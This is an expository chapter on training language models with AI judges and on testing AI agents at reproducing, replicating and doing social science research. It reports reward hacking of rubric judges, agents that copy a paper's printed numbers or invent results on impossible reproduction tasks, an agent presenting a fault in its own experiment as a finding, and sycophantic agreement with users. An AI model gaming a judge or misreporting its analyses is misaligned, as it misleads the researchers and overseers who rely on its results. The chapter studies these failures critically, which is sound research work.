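Training with an AI judge relies on the generation–verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this gap. One is factual, as when picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. The other is computational, since many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. The earlier example of a hundred voters is computational.

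Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap for open-ended work. Let $\bar G$ be the average quality of a single response from a model, and $\bar V^{(N)}$ the average quality of the response that the same model picks as the best of $N$ attempts. The model has a gap if, for some $N$,

$$\bar V^{(N)}-\bar G>0$$

In a test on short stories, two small Qwen models each compared its own attempts in pairs and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, used as the measure of quality, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for the larger model.

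Their training method uses this ability. A frozen copy of the original model compares new stories in pairs, at first on only one criterion. Every 100 training steps (a step is one update of the parameters), the method adds another criterion and gives it half the total weight, while the older ones share the other half. Motwani and colleagues add criteria because when they trained on a single one for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

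With a fixed rubric, improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps, while the changing rubric still produced gains after 1,000. On one fiction test, the model trained with the changing rubric beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the one trained with the fixed rubric. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to score well with an AI judge. On HealthBench, the changing rubric improved the score by 14.6% and the fixed rubric by 8.3%. On the part of the test whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the improvements were 25.4% with the changing rubric and 7.5% with the fixed one.

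The method still needs people to write the criteria, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. The 13 criteria for the health experiment also came from HealthBench's rubrics, so the training rewarded what the test measured.

A larger problem with extending these results to social science is that a story doesn't have to be true. A model may recognise a well-organised memo more easily than it can write one. But to recognise that Memo A is wrong, it has to identify the change of election date and work out why it matters, which is most of the work of writing Memo B. The gap between judging and writing may therefore be small for causal claims. For judgements of justice, the gap is hard even to measure, because its definition requires an independent measure of quality.

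### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A developer can also reward a response for resembling a good answer. The simplest way is to show both to a judge and ask for a mark. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, replace most of the judge's work with a mechanical comparison. Before training, a language model lists the key points in the reference answer and picks out keywords for each. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the response. Its score for a key point is

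$$\frac{\text{length of the longest run of keywords in the same order in both texts}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}$$

where the run may skip over other keywords. The program averages this over the key points, then averages the result with a style score from small programs that check features such as length and formatting. If there are several references, each key point counts the best match.

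A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 31.1 on five tests of open-ended tasks, compared with 28.8 when trained against a reward model and 28.3 when trained with rubrics and an AI judge. The gain is modest, but the method saves compute because it doesn't need a judge during training.

Keyword matching cannot distinguish a claim from its denial. Suppose the reference memo says that the new election date raised turnout, so the new rule may not be the cause. The keywords might be "election date", "turnout", "new rule" and "cause". A response saying that the election date did not affect turnout, so the new rule was the cause, contains all four in the same order and gets full marks for the point.

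A judge that read both texts would probably catch this, but its score would still depend on the reference being right. Where competent political theorists disagree, a good argument scores lower if someone on the other side wrote the reference. Several references help only if they cover the defensible positions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references, so different wordings could easily have shared the same mistakes.

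### Learning from what journals publish

Decisions about what to publish and where already record millions of judgements about research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used these decisions to train models in psychology, economics, communication, sociology, political science, management, business and finance, and public administration. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. A model then had to predict from the pitch which tier of journal had published the article.

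The models learned by supervised fine-tuning, with between about 2,100 and 5,600 labelled pitches per field. The test articles had all appeared after June 2025 and were not in the training set. Guessing would give 25%. The best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, where Gong and colleagues could recruit enough experts for a comparison, the results were:

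| Who predicted the tier (management) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading AI models of March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Best of those eleven | 38.8% |
| Journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Best fine-tuned model (4 billion parameters) | 59.2% |

The comparison with human experts is less decisive than it looks. Each of the 48 experts rated eight pitches, so a "majority" was usually two or three people. The 41.6% also excludes the 31 of 120 pitches on which the experts tied. The experts rarely agreed on a pitch's exact tier, though they agreed more about which pitches were better.

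The AI comparison has a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier, which guarantees a poor score when the tiers are equally common. When asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. General models could evidently rank the pitches fairly well, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

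The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a much better guide to their accuracy. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields and was lowest in political science, at 81.7%. Editors could use this confidence to sort submissions. Gong and colleagues propose doing so, with people reviewing the uncertain cases, instead of replacing peer review.

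But a model can predict journals very accurately without being able to identify good research. The pitches contain no results, so its predictions cannot be based on whether a finding is true. Training could teach a model which topics and phrases go with which journals, so the near-chance scores of untrained models are weak evidence for Gong and colleagues' claim that the trained model learned more than surface cues. When the researchers shortened the pitches, the smallest GPT model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests it had relied on details of the text. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it depended less on those details.

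In another test, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on the older articles also called too many pitches "exceptional". Gong and colleagues attribute this to tougher competition for space in top journals. If so, the model had partly learned how selective journals were at a particular time, which isn't a property of the ideas.

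Gong and colleagues answer that publication tier is a proxy for how a field evaluates work, "not a measure of objective merit". They defend the proxy by arguing that single reviewers are unreliable, but thousands of decisions together contain a consistent signal. Averaging removes random errors but preserves the errors that most reviewers share. Gong and colleagues accept that the models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms, and that good calibration doesn't remove this preference. A more direct test of quality would be whether, among articles from journals of the same tier, the models' ratings predict which findings replicate.

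Gong and colleagues built a judge but did not use it to train a writer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a judge to pick the more cited of two articles from the same field and year, then using it as the reward model for another model that proposes research ideas. This rewards ideas that resemble much-cited ones, whether those were cited for being right or for being fashionable.

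### When a higher score stops meaning better work

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem for an AI judge as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $r_{\text{true}}$ the real quality, $B$ the effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ random error. Early in training, a model can often raise its score by writing better responses. Later, it may be easier to raise $B$, for example by adding reassuring phrases, and the score then rises while quality stalls or falls.

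Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an extreme case in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. Accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%, mostly because responses grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line where the answer belonged. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, so the experiment doesn't show that it had lost legal knowledge.

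An imperfect judge doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge whose marks are all too high by the same amount. Such a judge still ranks responses correctly, so choosing the ones it scores highest does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of response, because training can exploit them.

Several groups have measured how soon this happens. They train a model against one judge and track quality with a stronger judge or a separate test. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model and rubrics in medicine and science. On the science test, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and dropped to about 46% by step 600. In medicine, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same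 responses climbed to 72%.

| Study | Training reward | When quality stopped keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | One criterion for fiction | About step 100 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubrics with a cheap judge | About step 200 (science) and 240 (medicine) |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical rubrics with a weak judge | Step 200 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical rubrics with a strong judge | Not by the end of training, on HealthBench |
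| Wang and colleagues | Rubrics plus a deliberately added bias | Between steps 68 and 478, and never in two of eight runs |

Step sizes differ between studies, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a few hundred steps is not a long training run. Wang and colleagues also found that models exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already common in good responses. In one set of runs, models were exploiting a bias towards certain words by step 116, but took until step 478 to exploit a bias towards self-praise. Similarly, if a judge of policy memos overvalues precise estimates, models could learn to exploit that early, because good memos often contain them.

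More human feedback helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the real improvement that a set of preference comparisons can support:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence that training allows from the original model, $\sigma$ the spread in quality among responses, and $p$ the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the model drift further doesn't help, and it makes the judge's errors easier to exploit. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that qualities are independent and normally distributed, but the predicted curve closely fitted experiments in which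 a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters.

Developers can also delay the decline. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single shortcut was rewarded every time, and the science score ended near 53% instead of 46%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) links larger judges to higher peak quality, though it draws on a small set of runs. Where part of a task has an answer key, a developer can combine answer-key and rubric rewards, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which the combination beat either alone. For the council's memo, a program could check the regression and a rubric could cover the rest.

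The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, but that requires a way to detect it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They measure how much the model's writing still changes when it can see the rubric. In their runs, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The signal shows when a model has stopped learning from its rubric, but it can't detect omissions from the rubric, such as the change of election date. Doctors can check a medical rubric for such omissions against known facts and outcomes, but political theorists can do this only for the factual parts of an argument.

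## Can AI agents reproduce, extend and carry out social science research?

Unlike a policy memo, a published empirical study contains numbers that a machine can compare with new work. Researchers have used these numbers to test AI agents, which are models that can open files, write and run code, read the output and work through many steps without help. The difficulty of a test depends on how much the agent receives. It may get the original code and data, the data with a description of the method, a claim to test on new data, or only a topic to investigate.

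### Rerunning the original code

Many journals require authors to deposit a replication package containing a study's data and code. Rerunning a package is often hard because the code may refer to folders on the author's computer or need software that has since changed. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test built from 54 packages in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Its 221 tasks involve reproducing results such as a value in a plot or a regression coefficient (the estimated change in an outcome that goes with a change in another variable). The team ran the code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. Ten tasks are impossible because data or code is missing, and the right answer is to report that. The team also removed titles and authors'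 names from the packages and blocked web searches.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right on average over three runs. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code repaired every broken package itself, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't install missing software or correct a file path. When Codex did answer, it was right 75.5% of the time. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

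Agents have improved quickly at this work. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier test with packages from computer science, medicine and social science. But Alizadeh and colleagues chose packages that they knew to work, so their 93.4% does not estimate how much published research an agent could reproduce. Outside such selected sets, incomplete packages are a major obstacle. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that succeeded on 87% of 92 political science studies that use instrumental variables, a common method for estimating causal effects. Its failures came from incomplete packages, not unstable computation.

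A high score could also come from memory, since a model may have read the published paper during training. Two results are evidence against this. Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2% of tasks) as on earlier ones (93.3%). When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to identify the anonymised papers, Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of them, and Codex for none.

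Claude Code and Codex both got every task right on 28 social science packages from CORE-Bench when they could see titles and authors' names. Without this information, Claude Code got 88.9% of tasks right and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or inferred some answers from knowing which paper they were working on, so a test that includes this information can overstate how much an agent has computed. Removing the names may also have broken some of the code, since Codex failed to answer 16.7% of the anonymised tasks and none of the others.

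The agents in the main test did not have the published papers. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test twice with the papers included. In the second repeat, they also told the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
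|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

When Claude Code could read the paper, its accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%, with 11 wrong answers in 30 attempts. Agents with access to the paper tended to give its printed number instead of reporting that they couldn't do the calculation.

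The confirmatory prompt did less harm to Claude Code than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. They compare its 70.0% accuracy with the original 100%, but the agent also had the paper in this test, so the fair comparison is with the 63.3% it scored with the paper alone. The prompt did more harm to Codex, whose accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 90.0% with the paper alone to 60.0% with both. Ten tasks are too few for precise estimates, but an invented result is a serious failure in an audit even if it is rare.

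Overall accuracy held steady or rose because the published number is the right answer on the other 211 tasks. On those tasks, an agent that runs the supplied code gets the same score as one that tries different analyses until the result matches, or one that copies the number from the paper. Copying gives a wrong answer only on the impossible tasks. A user who wants an independent check should therefore keep the published results away from the agent.

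### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Code records hundreds of small decisions that a paper leaves out. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild an analysis without the original code, using the data and a description of the method. The test used 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced in full. For each paper, a language model summarized the methods without the findings and copied the tables with the numbers blanked out. The agent then wrote new code to fill in the blanks, and a program compared each cell with the original. The results were hidden because agents that could see them in early versions of the experiment often copied them.

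Kohler and colleagues tried seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Depending on the combination, between 78% and 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 and the open-source program OpenCode, more than 80% of the coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, the range of values statistically compatible with the published estimate.

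These percentages leave out cells that an agent failed to fill in. The best combination produced 81% of the coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 74% of all coefficients, including the missing ones. Even the best agents came within 2% of the original, averaged over a table's cells, in only a little over a fifth of tables. Some large differences were harmless, as when a paper reported dollars and the data recorded cents.

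Another AI agent then compared the old and new code to find the causes of the discrepancies. Most often, the paper had omitted or misdescribed something the original code did. In one study, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper did not explain which number meant Democrats. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed it was 200. The example shows why a human expert working from the same description could also have got the wrong result. Because an AI agent identified the causes, they are less certain than the cell-by-cell scores.

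Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. The overall grade for a table, on a scale from A to E, usually changed by no more than one letter. Individual coefficients were much less stable, and the researchers estimate that about half differed significantly between runs by the same agent. The data were identical each time, so the differences came from the agent's choices. Many-analysts experiments have found that human analysts given the same data and question also reach different results. People rarely see how much one analyst's answer would vary, but a user can easily check this for an agent by running it again.

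The best agent, OpenCode with GPT-5.4, did better partly because it did more work. It took more than twice as many actions as the other combinations, and was the slowest and most expensive. Remembering papers from training seems to have helped little, since two agents did no better on five papers published before their training data ended than on five published afterwards, although only a large difference would be detectable with ten papers.

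### Testing a claim on new data

A result that arose by chance will reproduce perfectly, because the same data contain the same accident. Finding out whether a claim holds more widely requires replication on new data. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, built a test from 19 claims in fields such as economics, education, health and sociology. Human teams had already tested each claim on new data, after writing down what would count as success. Success usually meant a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. According to the table describing the benchmark, 14 claims met the criteria and 5 did not. (The article also gives another split, but it doesn't fit the reported scores.)

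The agent first had to search the web for suitable data, and did so poorly. GPT-5, the best of the four models tested, found at least one of the sources the human team had used for 63% of the claims, and all of them for 16%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the agent the right data and, in the main test, the human team's code. With this help, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 15 of the 19 claims, or 79%.

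An agent that always answered "the claim held up" would have scored 74% but missed every failure. The reported scores imply that GPT-5 recognised all five failures and wrongly rejected four of the 14 claims that had held up. An agent that errs towards rejecting claims could help people choose which ones to examine, but 19 claims are too few to show that GPT-5 reliably errs this way. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts less often when it didn't have the human team's code.

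A model could run the analysis well and still reach the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 scored 96 out of 100 on the computations, about the same as GPT-5, but agreed with the human team on only 11 of the 19 claims. A language model graded the computations, while the verdicts could be compared directly. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

A replication test also has a weaker ground truth than a reproduction test. A human replication can fail because the new sample is too small or the population differs in an important way, and it can succeed by chance. Agreement with the human verdict is evidence that the agent did what a competent team would have done, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true.

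### People working with an AI

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some were AI-led, which meant that members had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice.

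| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at events held between February and November 2024, so the 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone. Claude Code's results on SocSci-Repro-Bench, with no human involved, show how much has changed since then. The AI-led condition was also awkward because the model could not work directly on people's computers, so they passed files and code back and forth for it.

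The result for major errors may prove more lasting. Major errors are those that could affect a study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. Teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many of these as teams without it. The AI-assisted teams had everything the human-only teams had, so access to ChatGPT seems to have made people worse at the part of the work that depends most on understanding the study. People may have relied on the assistant instead of reading the code closely, but the experiment did not test this. The AI-assisted teams with the most experience of AI tools seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few such teams to be sure.

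A current model would probably find many more errors than GPT-4 did, and that could outweigh any loss of human attention. The 2024 experiment can't show whether it would. Testing this would require another randomised comparison with current agents, again including some studies with errors the organisers already know about.

### Flagging errors in thousands of economics articles

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. Their workflow reran the original calculations and compared the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

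A flag means that, according to the workflow, a calculation and a published result don't match. The cause could be a coding error that undermines the article, but it could also be a misprint, a newer version of the software, data the authors were not allowed to share, or a mistake by the workflow. The count doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it doesn't show that 78% of leading economics articles are unreliable.

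The number of results in each article matters too. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' sample had an average of 296 numbers in their published tables. Suppose that one number in every 200 produced a flag, and that the flags fell at random. The share of articles with at least one flag would then be

$$1-0.995^{296}\approx 0.77$$

or 77%. Real discrepancies tend to cluster, because one faulty line of code can change a whole table, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that flags in 78% of articles are compatible with a literature in which more than 99% of the printed numbers are right.

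Confirming an error takes more work than flagging a possible one. Someone has to trace the mismatch to its source, rule out harmless explanations and check whether correcting it changes a conclusion, preferably after hearing from the authors. Schwartz and colleagues treat their counts as provisional because they keep improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases, then apply the changes to the whole collection, and because the calculations for appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

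*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) provides a rough baseline from human checks of 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible, and about 25% of the studies had coding errors, excluding minor problems such as missing software. The two projects used different samples and counted different things, so the gap between 25% and 78% doesn't mean that the AI workflow found three times as many real errors. Some of its flags are probably trivial or mistaken, and others may be errors that human readers missed for years. Experts could estimate the share of each by checking a random sample of the flags.

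The workflow also tested, in 1,908 articles, whether removing a single unit of data, such as one person or one country, would change the estimates. In 963 of those articles, removing one unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%, which means that the estimate either reversed direction or more than doubled.

Suppose five cities adopt instant-runoff voting and their turnout changes by −1, −1, 0, 0 and +7 percentage points. Turnout rises by 1 point on average, but without the last city it falls by half a point. Readers would want to know that the apparent benefit depends entirely on one city, and anyone with the data can confirm it.

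The figure of 963 articles may still overstate the problem. An estimate close to zero can change by more than 100% without practical consequence, as when an effect of 0.1 points becomes −0.1. An article with a hundred estimates also has a hundred chances to contain a fragile one, and its main claim may not depend on that one. And an influential unit is not necessarily a mistake, since a study of world trade should be sensitive to whether it includes China. A sensitivity test identifies findings that depend on very little data, but deciding whether that matters takes knowledge of the subject.

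The workflow also made improvements, which are easier to check because a reader can run the original and improved versions and compare the answers. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Some of the gains came from ordinary good programming and others from better mathematical methods.

For 923 articles, about a fifth of the total, the workflow developed an extension, meaning an analysis missing from the original but consistent with its goals and assumptions. This comes closer to doing research, but the count doesn't show how many of the extensions economists would consider worth publishing, or how many the original authors had tried and abandoned.

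Extending a study to later years is more informative because the new data can contradict the original finding. Muravyev (2026), cited by Schwartz and colleagues, used a language model to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases, then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. Finance suits this approach because its databases keep growing, so the model doesn't have to search for new data, which GPT-5 did badly in ReplicatorBench.

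### Original research

In all the tests of reproduction and replication, someone knew the expected answer before the agent started. Reproduction is largely verifiable, since a program can compare the agent's number with the published one. Developers could train models on it with RLVR, as they do with mathematics and code. Success shows that a model can complete a long analysis and repair what is broken along the way, which is valuable. But the original researchers had already chosen the question, the data, the measures and the comparison, so success is only limited evidence of the model's judgement.

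An agent that does original research has to make these choices, and it can try many of them. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, warns that agents make it quick and easy to search through different versions of an analysis, which increases the number of choices that readers never see. It proposes logging the whole search and then testing the result on data that the agent has not used. In an example about combining several economic forecasts into one, agents searching independently found methods that improved on the benchmarks from an earlier study, and the held-back data helped to separate robust improvements from chance results in the sample. This remedy suits forecasting because the outcomes eventually become known, but it would not help to show whether an agent had chosen a sensible measure of polarisation.

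Agents can also do poorly on research that can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new machine-learning technique that matched the improvement achieved by a recent human paper the models had never seen. Although the agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best efforts reached only 15% of that improvement. This early version of the test used a single human paper for comparison, and machine learning differs from social science in many ways. Still, the result suggests that the lack of an answer key is not the only obstacle to original research by agents, even though AI systems of the same period have proved famous conjectures in mathematics.

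Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has run a broader test on its own work, which includes collecting data, analysing them and writing up the findings. This work is closer to empirical social science than the tasks in most tests of AI research. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

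In that round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be familiar to a social scientist. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking its arithmetic against an answer key would not have revealed the mistake, because the code had run and the percentage was presumably correct, but the agent had treated a fault in its experiment as evidence about the models' abilities.

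Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

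These scores come from a small number of tasks at one organisation, whose staff set the standard. They may also understate what models can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October test after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month, so any statement about what agents can't do in research may soon be out of date.

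Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for improving an agent's research by having it review its own drafts, because the review helps only if the agent can recognise a better analysis. When an agent reproduces a study, researchers can correct for this preference by checking its result against the published number, but in original research someone who understands the subject has to judge the work.

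## Do AI analysts reach the conclusion the user wants?

A researcher who gives an agent a dataset usually hopes for a particular result, and the wording of the request often reveals which one. Most datasets allow several reasonable analyses, so an agent can deliver that result without stating anything false by reporting only the analysis that supports it. Whether agents do this depends partly on their training and partly on how much freedom the analysis leaves them.

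### How training can reward agreement

Preference training can make a model agree with everyone, even though developers don't intend this. Suppose a user is convinced that a voting reform raised turnout and asks a model to confirm it from figures that can't show this. One response agrees, and another correctly explains why the figures can't show it. Raters who are short of time or share the user's belief may prefer the first.

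A slight preference is enough. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one response to the other. Training against those scores, with the KL penalty described earlier, has a known optimum:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

If raters choose the agreeable response 55% of the time, the reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that response by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that wrongly agreed in 20% of such cases before training would then do so in 65%. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the example shows how a narrow majority among raters can lead a model to wrongly agree in most such cases.

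There is evidence that raters reward agreement. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed that assistants change their answers to match a user's stated belief, and traced part of this to preference data that favoured agreement over correctness. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, suggest that it may also come from training on human writing that contains a good deal of motivated reasoning.

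Recent models are still sycophantic, though estimates of how much vary. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026) reported sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures measure different things. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use the word for anything from accepting a false claim to praising too much or holding back criticism. Personal advice also seldom has a known right answer. Data analysis is a cleaner test because the user's hopes don't affect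 which conclusion the data support.

### Seventy-three teams, one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams estimated effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, though nobody had pressed them for a particular result.

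The survey asked about six areas of policy, including jobs, pensions and housing, and a team could analyse each area separately or combine all six into a scale. The team could measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country, by new arrivals or by the change over time. These two choices allow 21 combinations, and three possible sets of countries and two types of regression raise the total to 126. Each complete set of choices is called a specification.

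In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, not one. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, in which case two teams with different results could both be right. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's objection makes the disagreement less alarming, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only one team's paper, since that team could present its result as a test of the general claim.

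### The same task for two agents

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did it 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. Each time, it wrote a plan, chose its variables and countries, ran the regressions and wrote a conclusion. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original 73.

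| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications estimated | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Effect significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Effect significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Typical similarity of two specifications | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. The number of specifications supports this, but the last row of the table is evidence against it for Codex. The researchers coded every specification on 174 yes-or-no choices, then compared specifications in pairs, dividing the number of choices marked yes in both by the number marked yes in at least one. Codex's specifications were much more alike than the human teams', so 20 researchers who all relied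 on Codex would probably have explored a narrower range of methods than 20 who worked without it.

Claude Code tended to make different analytical choices from the human teams. Its preferred regression included both existing immigrants and new arrivals, which none of the 342 human specifications did as their main approach. Half of its runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

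The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams. For questions about jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's estimates were statistically distinguishable from the human ones. Both agents differed from the humans on the combined scale. Codex also differed on pensions, and Claude Code on housing and health. The agents could search the web and the question is well known, so part of the agreement may come from published results rather than independent analysis.

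### A belief and an instruction

The experiment separates two layers of an analysis: the choice of methods (the design layer) and the step from the estimates to a conclusion about the hypothesis (the verdict layer). To see which layer a user can influence, Alizadeh and colleagues reran the task with two different additions to the prompt.

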